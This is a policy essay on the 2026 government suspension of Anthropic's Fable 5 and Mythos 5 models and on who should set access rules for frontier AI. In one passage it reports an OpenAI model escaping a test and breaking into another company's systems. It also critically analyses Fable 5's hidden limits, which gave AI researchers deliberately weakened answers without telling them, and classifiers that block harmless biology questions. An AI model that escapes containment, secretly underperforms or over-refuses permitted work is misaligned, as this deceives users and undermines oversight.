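Peter Swire, a former White House adviser who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, thought the government had wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, he said export controls were just the legal tool it had used. If he is right, the department used a law about foreigners to stop Americans from using the models, which no law clearly allowed it to do.

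### Speed, reasons and appeal

The government acted within about a day of Amazon's warning. If the jailbreak had given the public Mythos 5's abilities, acting that quickly might have prevented serious attacks, and a slower procedure with public comments would have been useless. A brief suspension while experts checked the evidence would have been defensible even if the danger later proved small.

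But this suspension had no fixed end date. Anthropic said on the first day that other public models could find the same flaws. CAISI could presumably have tested that claim within days, but Fable 5 stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

It is also unclear how much expert advice Lutnick had before he signed the letter. Kessler told the House committee that technical assessment was CAISI's job, which left open whether CAISI had examined Amazon's report by then. He confirmed that other departments had conducted no review, and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary licence applications, but don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

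The secrecy made it harder to rule out bad motives. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* noted that OpenAI's comparable security tools stayed available. These facts do not prove that the government was punishing Anthropic, since Mythos 5 was also the strongest model for this work. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the department could have ended the speculation by publishing the threat and the steps needed to deal with it. The American board in the bird flu dispute had published its reasons even though some of its evidence was secret.

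Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the order's critics could not find out what standard an application had to meet. Four House members from both parties asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) what would persuade the department to lift the order and who would decide. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before the order.

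Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. It was large enough to have its technical staff meet officials almost every day, and a small developer might have waited much longer. The people who relied on Fable 5 had no part in the talks.

### The effect on users abroad

The settlement on 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees. Defenders abroad still had to wait, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

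Excluding people by nationality can weaken American security. Swire pointed out that American banks are connected to European ones, so an attacker can get into an American bank through a poorly defended partner abroad. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, feared that foreign customers would turn from American companies to Chinese models, which the US government has no control over.

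However, a foreign intelligence agency would also have lost access. How much protection that gave depends on how good the agency's alternatives were. Schneier, who criticised Anthropic over Project Glasswing, thought other frontier models were at most a few months behind. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves*, he concluded that any ban could only briefly delay the problem.

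### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to promise a different approach. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he credited American success in AI partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". The order told agencies to design a voluntary scheme by 1 August. According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the scheme would let developers give the government access to models with advanced security abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The Treasury would lead a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

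The order expressly ruled out creating a mandatory licensing or preclearance system, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained. Lutnick's letter did not formally contradict this, because he used powers the department already had. But the result for Anthropic was still a compulsory licence, seven weeks before the voluntary scheme was due.

The action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave other developers reason to treat the executive order's voluntary scheme as mandatory. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the government. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the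 executive order.

It also gives developers fewer protections than an openly compulsory one could. A licensing law could give every company the same standard of evidence, deadline for decisions and right of appeal. Anthropic had asked for something similar, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

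After an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems in July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The sponsors were Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the House letter about Fable 5, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. In June, Lieu and his colleagues had asked Lutnick what evidence the government needs, who examines it, whether the developer gets a chance to fix the problem, and what the developer must do to get the model back. The same questions would apply to any legal power to shut down a model.

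## Whether developers have the right to decide

A virologist whom Anthropic turns away could ask the company much the same questions that the House members asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the June order. But Lutnick works for an elected president, while Anthropic's managers answer to a board and investors whom most people affected by their rules had no part in choosing.

### Wise, lawful and legitimate

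People debating AI restrictions often mix up three questions: whether a restriction is wise, whether a company may legally impose it, and whether the company has the right to set rules that a whole profession depends on. The answers can differ for the same restriction.

A restriction is wise if it prevents more harm than it causes, whoever made it. An elected legislature could choose a worse threshold for blocking than a company with no authority to set one.

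The legal question is easier for the companies. In the United States, a business can generally decide what its product does and whom to sell it to, within limits set by laws against deception, discrimination and anticompetitive conduct. Anthropic probably doesn't need permission to block virology questions. It would face more legal risk if it misled customers about what they were buying or used a safety rule to shut out a competitor.

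Legitimacy is the right to make rules for others, as distinct from the power to enforce them. A shop hardly needs it to refuse a customer, because the customer can go to another shop. But when only a few companies sell the tools scientists need to do their best work, and those companies apply similar rules, a refusal starts to resemble a regulation. How close AI developers are to that position depends on the request. Open-weight models can answer many short questions about viruses, but someone who needs the strongest available model for months of protein design has very few companies to ask.

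### The case for developers

A developer's first argument for the right to decide is that it owns the model. Anthropic built Claude with investors' money, and nobody has an inherent right to Claude's help. This is a convincing defence of refusing, but it doesn't settle the terms on which a company may refuse. Electricity companies own their power lines, but the law limits when they can disconnect customers because people can't easily manage without power. Ownership alone likewise justifies less as a profession comes to depend more on a model.

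Developers are also responsible for harm their models do. If Fable 5 helped somebody make a weapon, the public would blame Anthropic and victims might sue. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's share offering prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI already faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It would be unfair to hold a company responsible for its model's answers while denying it control over them.

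But this responsibility mostly covers one kind of mistake. Victims may sue a company that answers a harmful request, but hardly anybody sues over a harmless question that went unanswered. A patient whose treatment arrives a year late will never find out that a filter delayed the research. A developer that thinks only about its own liability will therefore underestimate the loss from blocking a harmless request, which the first section called *B*, and will block too much.

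Another argument for letting developers decide is that they know their models best. The developer trained the model, runs most of the tests and sees how people use it, while outside testers see what the developer shows them. Developers therefore have a strong claim to be heard on how much uplift a model provides, but they have no special insight into how many students' questions are worth leaving unanswered to prevent one attack, because that is a value judgement. They can also share much of what they know, as they do when they let government institutes test a model before its release.

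A better argument for letting developers decide is that they can act faster than governments. Anthropic rebuilt a classifier and got Fable 5 back online less than three weeks after Amazon's warning. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Amodei has some support in Congress. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the principles in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by new technology.

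Governments can act quickly, as the June order showed, though in that case they did not publish their evidence. The need for speed justifies letting a developer impose a restriction on the day it discovers a danger, but it does not justify leaving the developer as the restriction's only judge six months later, when others have had time to review it.

The last argument for letting developers decide is that no law yet settles who may use these capabilities. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that regulations and company safety frameworks set out what developers must do as their models grow more capable, but contain little about who may use those capabilities. If developers waited for a legislature to fill the gap, the decision would fall to whoever typed the request, and it is hard to see how that would be more legitimate than a company's filter.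 This gives developers good reason to set rules now, but it also requires them to give way once a competent institution is ready to take over.

### Schneier and Lie's objection

In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie (2026) made the fullest recent case against letting developers decide. They wrote the essay in April, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. They accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly and that it made sense to let the largest software vendors patch their products first.

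They objected first that Anthropic had described many of the model's successes but had not said how often it reported flaws in sound code. A model that finds hundreds of real flaws is much less impressive if it also produces thousands of false alarms that experts have to check. Without the false alarm rate, the public could not judge how dangerous the model was or whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

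Schneier and Lie also doubted that 50 organisations had the necessary expertise. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and popular open-source projects, and are likely to do worse on industrial control systems, medical devices and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the knowledge the model lacks. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted specialists in such fields, including academics, to have access.

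Schneier and Lie objected that Anthropic alone was deciding which critical systems got defended first. They argued that, with limited staff and money, it would overlook something, and that a missed flaw in a hospital's software, for example, would harm people who "never had a say". They concluded that a democratic society should not let a for-profit company make this choice. They expected regulation eventually, after long consultation. Until then they wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for researchers at universities and civil society groups.

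The point about consent is powerful, but it applies equally to releasing a model. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everybody in April, the hospital's patients would have borne the risk of an attack without having a say. Removing Fable 5's biology filter would have lacked the consent of people who might die in a pandemic, just as imposing it lacked the consent of patients waiting for a drug. The lack of consent is therefore a reason to change who decides, but it doesn't show whether to restrict or release a model.

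The companies' financial interests provide a clearer argument against them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei sincerely worries about AI's dangers, but notes that Anthropic still prepared to sell shares to the public. He thinks the regulations Amodei favours all benefit Anthropic. Amodei (2026) had conceded part of the problem a few days earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom" and make AI's risks worse.

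As with Anthropic's drug programme, though, commercial interest can lead a company to restrict too little, to win customers, or too much, to hold back competitors. An outsider who knows only that the company makes money can't tell whether a rule is likely to be too loose or too strict, and has to ask who gains from that particular rule.

Users also cannot appeal a company's decision to anybody outside it. Even people who think Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen the right rules should object to this, because good rules still produce wrong decisions.

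### Replies to the essay

Schneier also posted the essay on his blog, as *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, and readers there criticised it. One pointed out that it never discussed the risk of the wider access it recommended, and asked how much worse the danger of abuse would get once professors shared the model with their graduate students. Schneier and Lie asked mainly for more information and said this need not mean making the model widely available. But funded access for academics would let more people use it, and they did not say who would vet those people.

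Another reader doubted that legislation could keep up, since lawmakers might spend six months on rules for a product that changes profoundly within three. This is a good objection to a law that lists what models are allowed to do, but a weaker one to a law that specifies who must review a restriction and how quickly, because such a law would not need rewriting for each new model.

A third reader compared Anthropic's choice to triage, where there isn't enough help for everybody and those who go without have no say in the decision. But a hospital does not invent its order of priority in private, and a doctor who ignored the accepted order to favour a business partner would have to explain why to somebody outside the hospital.

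The essay's complaint about unilateral power is strongest if Anthropic's claims for its model are true. But Schneier and Lie also report that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. If those models can do most of what Mythos Preview does, excluded defenders have lost less than the essay suggests, and Anthropic has less power over whose systems get protected.

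Anthropic has since met some of their demands by publishing running totals of flaws and admitting more organisations, but it chose which figures to publish and when to widen access.

### Standards for rule-makers without voters

Many bodies that make rules across borders, such as the World Trade Organization, have no electorate. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that it would be unrealistic to demand full democracy or perfect justice from such bodies, but wrong to accept whatever they did just because they were useful.

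By their standard, an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must not persist in serious injustice, and it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better. It must also live up to its stated procedures and goals. Outsiders can't judge any of this without reliable information, so the institution must supply it and let people challenge its conduct and aims.

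AI developers fail on consent, because democratic governments mostly tolerate the companies' access rules rather than agree to them. The developers do better on comparative benefit, since no other institution could take over yet. This is the caretaker argument again, but Buchanan and Keohane make its time limit explicit by saying that an institution's claim to rule weakens when a clearly better one becomes available and could replace it without unreasonable difficulty.

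The philosopher Seth Lazar examines private power, especially the power companies exercise through algorithms. His *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) separates what power is used for from how it is used and who uses it. A company that prevents bioterrorism is using its power for a good purpose, but it may be unable to justify how it uses that power or why it should be the one to use it. Lazar argues that members of a democratic community should be able to find out whether power over them is being used properly, so the powerful owe explanations to the public as well as to the individual. On this view, Anthropic would have to tell a chemist that a classifier had flagged a question, and also tell the public enough to judge whether its classifiers were blocking the right things.

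These standards can be turned into six practical tests. Most come fairly directly from the two works, but the test about appeals is based more on the legal principle that nobody should judge their own case.

| Test | What a developer would have to do | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Say what it restricts and who can qualify for more access | A restriction that users discover only by running into it |
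| Reasons | Explain what harm a rule prevents and how many wrongful blocks it accepts in return | An appeal to "safety" with no estimate of either |
| Outside review | Show the evidence to people it does not control, in confidence where necessary | A review by a firm that the developer can dismiss for an unwelcome finding |
| Appeal | Let somebody who had no part in the first decision reverse it within a fixed time | An invitation to apply again |
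| Control of conflicts of interest | Keep people who would gain from a refusal out of the decision | Anthropic's drug researchers helping to vet rival laboratories |
| A way to change the rules | Let affected people propose changes, and answer them publicly | A feedback button that nobody has to reply to |

The tests allow some secrecy. A developer can publish a rule against helping with dangerous viruses without listing the topics its classifier looks for. A company that passed all six tests would still lack a government's mandate, but a scientist who disagreed with a rule would have more reason to put up with it for now.

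The burden on a developer should grow with how much its users depend on it. A developer with 50 customers might only need to publish its rules. A small AI company could fairly object that nobody asks a newspaper to hold hearings before rejecting an article. That objection is much less convincing from a company whose rules decide whether a university laboratory can use one of the best research tools in the world.

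### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

One of Anthropic's restrictions failed the tests. When the company released Fable 5 on 9 June, the model had safeguards for frontier AI development as well as for biology and security. If it detected a request related to frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, it gave a deliberately weakened answer.

Biology and security users saw a notice when a weaker model replaced Fable 5, but AI researchers got no notice. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card described the limits on researchers as "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended them as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

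Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease also involves developing AI. A limit on AI research can therefore affect biologists whose biology questions are harmless.

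By the next day Anthropic had apologised. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The case illustrates why publishing a rule is not enough. Anthropic disclosed the limits, so a determined reader could learn that they existed, but nobody could tell whether they had affected a particular answer. A researcher who asked Fable 5 why a training run had failed might get bad advice, follow it, and abandon a promising idea. If the model had openly refused, the researcher would have lost a few minutes and gone to another model. In Lazar's terms, Anthropic had told the public about its power in general while preventing the people subject to it from knowing when it was used.

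Hiding the limits also made them harder to correct, because users can't report a block they don't know about. Some of the 0.03% would have been mistakes, and those might have gone unnoticed for months.

Secrecy can make a restriction harder to evade, because a user who sees an open refusal knows the classifier has caught them and can rephrase the request until it gets through. Banks hide some of their fraud checks for the same reason. But this reason applies at least as strongly to somebody seeking help with a biological weapon, and Anthropic gave visible notices in those cases. Perhaps the company thought rival AI developers would probe its safeguards more skilfully than terrorists would, but it still seems odd to be more open about the restrictions that guard against mass death.

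The limits do even worse on conflicts of interest. Anthropic develops frontier AI, and its rule made its product less useful to potential competitors. The safety argument may still have been sincere. Amodei has since argued that the whole industry should slow down, and somebody who believes that has a reason not to help other developers go faster. But the rule slowed only other people, and it would have been much more credible if it had also limited what Anthropic's own staff could do with the model.

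The rule also seems to have been broader than its stated reason required. Nathan Lambert, who led work on open models at the research institute AI2, argued in his blog post *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic had no good reason to restrict academics and nonprofit researchers and should have given them access without the safeguards from the start. A university group studying how models learn is unlikely to overtake a frontier developer. If the worry was about reckless competitors, Anthropic could have exempted people who were plainly not competitors.

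Anthropic's reversal ended the secrecy by adding a notice, but the restriction and the conflict of interest remained. Lambert could now test whether Fable 5 was restricting his work. He said the silent manipulation had lost more of his trust than an open limit would have, and he expected Anthropic to keep restricting AI research. One reader replied that the classifier had flagged a question about why so little research had followed up a 2012 paper.

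Public criticism changed the policy in about a day, which is encouraging and faster than any regulator could have acted. But the critics included well-known researchers with large audiences. A doctoral student with the same complaint would probably not have changed the policy, so a right of appeal is better than relying on critics' reputations.

### Licensing by law

A law could settle who may use the most dangerous capabilities. It might require a licence for certain kinds of access, set out who qualifies, give a regulator a deadline for decisions and let rejected applicants appeal to a court or tribunal. Voters could remove the politicians who wrote it. Companies can adopt similar deadlines and appeals, but they don't have a mandate from voters to make these decisions.

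The main weakness of licensing is that laws are slow and blunt. Toh and Jain give the example of the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold eventually covers the wrong models. A law can avoid this by setting procedures and leaving the thresholds to a regulator. That requires a great deal of trust in the regulator, and the June order against Fable 5 makes it easy to imagine a regulator using a licence to punish a company.

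Amodei proposed legislation of this general kind in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic says it has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily.

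Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules that suit it. Karpf had made a similar complaint about Amodei's September essay, saying that Anthropic wanted the government to require practices the company had already adopted. That would help Anthropic, since its rivals would have to catch up, but a rule can help the company that proposes it and still be good. The speed limits would also bind Anthropic, unlike its limits on other people's AI research.

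Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is harder to answer. In September Amodei compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He noted that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and predicted that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. The arrangement reminded him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

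The November plan deals with half of this by requiring the evaluators by law. The other half is about the evaluators' pay and careers. A law could deal with that by charging the companies a levy, using the money to have a public body hire the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working for a developer for some years after they leave.

The five principles would mainly govern how companies build and test models, so a laboratory that OpenAI or Anthropic had wrongly turned away would still have nowhere to appeal. A licensing law meant to make access rules legitimate would need a sixth principle focused on users.

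The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, also favours regulation, but its argument starts with the companies' own conduct. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Amos Toh wants the government to examine systemic failures so that it can develop meaningful rules. He also argues, in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

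MacCarthy and Beier (2026) take up his point in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, noting that last summer's AI break-ins at Hugging Face and at government websites in Australia and the United States happened during research and testing, before the companies had released the models involved. Restrictions on customers could not have prevented any of these break-ins.

Most of the debate about access overlooks how developers themselves use their models. A developer that keeps a dangerous model from the public protects people from each other, but its own staff still use the model with fewer limits than anyone else. If a company has the right to restrict others because the technology is dangerous, that danger is also a reason for others to restrict the company.

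### The White House accord

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Each company agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump described the accord as "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

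The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work.

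Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the arrangement balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

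The accord is a modest step towards outside review. Its main weakness is that the companies hire their own auditors and face no stated penalty for ignoring them, so Karpf's comparison with Enron fits the accord even better than it fits Amodei's evaluators. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to.

The accord also doesn't measure what matters to people who have been refused access. Duball describes controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour and stop it from breaking into other systems. An auditor could find that a company fully meets those requirements even if its classifier blocks many of the country's virologists.

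### Independent standards bodies

Toh and Jain would give the decision to independent evaluators and divide AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use small models meant for learning, even anonymously. More capable models for research and business would require registration as their abilities grew, and only vetted organisations could use frontier systems. An assessor would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest rating would decide the tier. A biological design tool could therefore be placed in a higher tier than an equally capable general chatbot.

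National AI safety institutes would run the scheme in their own countries, and an international body would set common criteria. Toh and Jain compare this body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards that let computers communicate. An independent body could pass the tests on reasons and outside review more easily than a company, and it wouldn't be selling the product.

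The main weakness of a standards body for AI is enforcement. The internet's standards work largely because everybody gains by following them, and a network that ignored them would cut itself off. But an AI developer may gain customers by ignoring a safety standard, so the body would need to be backed by law or by large buyers who refused to deal with developers outside the scheme.

Independence would not guarantee sensible rules either. Fable 5 is a frontier system, so under a literal reading of the three tiers, only vetted organisations could use it. Anthropic's classifiers frustrate many biologists, but they at least let the general public use the model for other work.

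### Professional bodies and the public

Doctors and lawyers in many countries answer to professional bodies that admit members, set standards and expel people who break them. Biologists and security testers could have similar bodies, which would know the field well enough to recognise a strange research project. They could also give each scientist one certificate that every developer accepted, so the scientist wouldn't have to satisfy each company separately. Anthropic already takes recognised accreditation into account when security testing firms apply for access.

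However, a profession tends to see its own work as safe and valuable. Participants at the WHO meeting on the H5N1 papers, who included the two researchers and their funders, preferred full publication. That may have been the right answer, but a group of flu researchers would probably have given it either way. This bias is the main weakness of leaving the decision to professions. Many skilled bug hunters also have no formal qualifications, and might find a professional body harder to join than a company's programme.

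The public could help decide how many harmless questions a filter should block to stop a harmful one, since neither developers nor scientists have special authority to make that value judgement. A randomly chosen panel could hear from virologists and security specialists before answering. Anthropic tried something related in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow.

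A panel's main weakness is that it can only advise. The developer chooses the questions and can ignore the answers, and some of the evidence about weapons would have to be kept from the panel. It is also unclear which public should be asked, since Anthropic's users live in many countries and a pandemic could start in any of them. A panel would be most useful for setting the general level of acceptable risk every year or two, and of little use for urgent decisions such as how to respond to a jailbreak.

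### Open release

A developer can also give up the power to decide by publishing its model's files. Toh and Jain oppose this for frontier systems but acknowledge its benefits. People can run an open model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and fields, and audit it without permission. They depend less on a few companies, and no company can suspend a virologist's access on suspicion.

The main weakness of open release is that nobody can recall the model or keep its safeguards in place. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. Tests of the original model are then weak evidence of how the altered copies people use will behave.

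This hardly matters for weaker models, because the harm someone can do with them is limited, but it could matter enormously for a model like Mythos 5. The developer would still be deciding for people who never agreed to it, and the decision could not be corrected in August, as a filter that blocks too much could be.

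## Who is shut out, and whether that is unjust

When a developer vets its users, approval can depend on which country a virologist's university is in or whether it has the required contract. Virologists in Taipei and Boston may therefore be treated differently, whereas a developer that publishes its model's files treats them the same. Some critics think this makes the companies' rules unfair, even if the rules make everyone safer.

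### The inequality objection

In its most careful version, the objection has five premises:

1. People's access to the strongest biology and security abilities depends largely on their institution, their country and their money.
2. These are poor measures of how dangerous someone is. A careful virologist at a poor university is no more of a threat than a careful one at a rich university.
3. The restricted models give approved users an advantage that grows, because the models keep improving and because early results bring in grants, staff and customers.
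4. It is unjust to put disadvantaged people further behind if a different rule would protect the public about as well.
5. Such rules exist. For example, a company could check individual scientists as well as organisations.

The conclusion is that a few companies' safety rules unjustly widen the gaps between rich and poor laboratories, between large and small software projects, and between the United States and other countries.

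There is little evidence yet that approved laboratories are gaining a growing advantage, but it is too early to tell, since OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April and Anthropic introduced its life sciences programme in September. A growing advantage is plausible because Anthropic's programme has already moved from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2, while other biologists' dual-use questions still go to Opus 5.

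The objection combines three complaints, about access, protection and having a say. A scientist may be unable to use the tool. A hospital may be less safe than others because nobody has scanned the software it runs. A profession or a government may have no part in making the rules.

Wider access would not settle all three complaints. If Anthropic approved every qualified scientist and security team, the complaint about access would disappear. The complaint about protection would shrink, but a clinic with no security staff would still have nobody to run the scans or install the fixes. The complaint about having a say would remain in full, because Anthropic would have made the decision alone and could reverse it.

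*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes access to AI from participation in its development and governance. It finds that a few countries dominate both, while most of Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia is largely excluded. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) similarly distinguishes preparedness from representation. Countries outside the first group of testers have less information and less time to prepare for a new model, and little part in setting the standards for testing it.

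### Who is left out

Anthropic and OpenAI have announced totals for some of their schemes, but their announcements and help pages don't break down approved users by country or type of institution. Outsiders therefore can't compare, for example, approval rates in Brazil and the United States. They have to rely on the companies' rules, a few lists of partners and accounts from people who could not get in.

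Some of that testimony comes from OpenAI's user forum. In September 2026 a subscriber of about three years started a thread called *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. The subscriber had left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work overnight on a research task with a deadline, but it had stopped with a notice about biological safety. The subscriber argued that scientists in Brazil and other countries already have worse access to computers, software and laboratory supplies, and that AI tools could make up for some of this but the restrictions were adding another barrier.

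A virologist in Taiwan replied that their university had no institutional account and no budget for one, so researchers there paid for personal accounts. OpenAI's filter had blocked a question about whether infected cells become more or less acidic as a virus multiplies, and the virologist blamed the words "virus" and "replication" for the block. An immunology student in the United States said that the limits affected half of their work and that they could not apply as an individual. In July, another user, csernab, had written in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research* that trusted access seemed to exist only in the United States, or was hard for individuals to get.

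These posts can't show how common the problem is, because the writers are mostly anonymous, approved users have little reason to post, and nobody can check what the blocked requests contained. But OpenAI's rules confirm part of the complaint. The company does not admit independent scientists, and it offers its free Academic Plan only to university laboratories in the United States. The American student's supervisor could apply for the whole laboratory for free, while the Taiwanese virologist's university would first have to buy an Enterprise or Business agreement.

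The virologist seems to have been shut out mainly by a lack of money. Safety doesn't explain this difference well, because OpenAI accepts applications from organisations abroad that have a paid agreement, so it evidently believes it can vet them.

Maintainers of open-source software have better access than they had in the spring. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations in June, it wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if that meant only 200,000, about one in a thousand had access to Mythos Preview. Since July, anyone has been able to scan source code with Opus 5, and individuals who pass Anthropic's checks can now use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. Many volunteers still lack time to read the vulnerability reports they receive.

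Small businesses have a similar problem. *Anthropic's Mythos sparks governance fears over cyber risk* (Knowles, 2026) reported in April that organisations outside the partner circle faced the same change in risk as those inside it. Julian Totzek-Hallhuber of the security company Veracode told Knowles that organisations take more than five months on average to fix vulnerabilities. Veracode sells tools for this work, so it benefits if the problem seems urgent. But if the figure is roughly right, many businesses would be slow to benefit from getting a better scanner.

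Governments outside the first partner lists had to negotiate. *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, by the software company SoftwareSeni, notes that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was not a partner at the launch, though Britain's AISI had trusted status. Anthropic reportedly admitted ENISA and other organisations in June. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the Commerce Department's order, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept their access to the preview model, while ENISA lost its access.

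The June expansion mostly reached rich countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a Financial Times list of 15 countries besides the United States. The list includes India and 14 high-income countries, which are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, South Korea and nine others in Europe and Asia. None is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. The list came from one unnamed person and may be incomplete. Few Indian organisations got access, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that their names were secret.

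### Do the rules help the people they exclude?

Defenders of the restrictions can reply that open release would also harm some people more than others. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, argues in *Risky Business* that gaps in healthcare and biosecurity make countries in the Global South particularly vulnerable to biological threats. If a filter prevents an outbreak, people in those countries may benefit the most. Similarly, if a restriction prevents a cyberattack, a hospital with old computers and no security team could benefit the most.

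This reply supports restricting dangerous help, but it does little to justify how the companies choose their exceptions. A vaccine laboratory in São Paulo with the same safety controls as one in Boston is no more likely to start an outbreak, and approving it might help a region with weak defences prepare for one. The reply also assumes that the restriction works. If an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model, poor countries lose the research and are no safer.

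Defenders also point out that repairs to shared software protect people who never had access. This is clearly true of Firefox, since a small charity that uses the browser benefits from Mozilla's repairs even if it can't use Mythos itself.

But most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by November had no known patch, and some devices never receive patches. Organisations also use a lot of software that nobody in the project uses. A hospital records system written for one small country might be vital there, but Anthropic looked mainly for partners whose failure could affect more than 100 million people. In a country of five million, even a failure of the national power grid would affect far fewer people than that.

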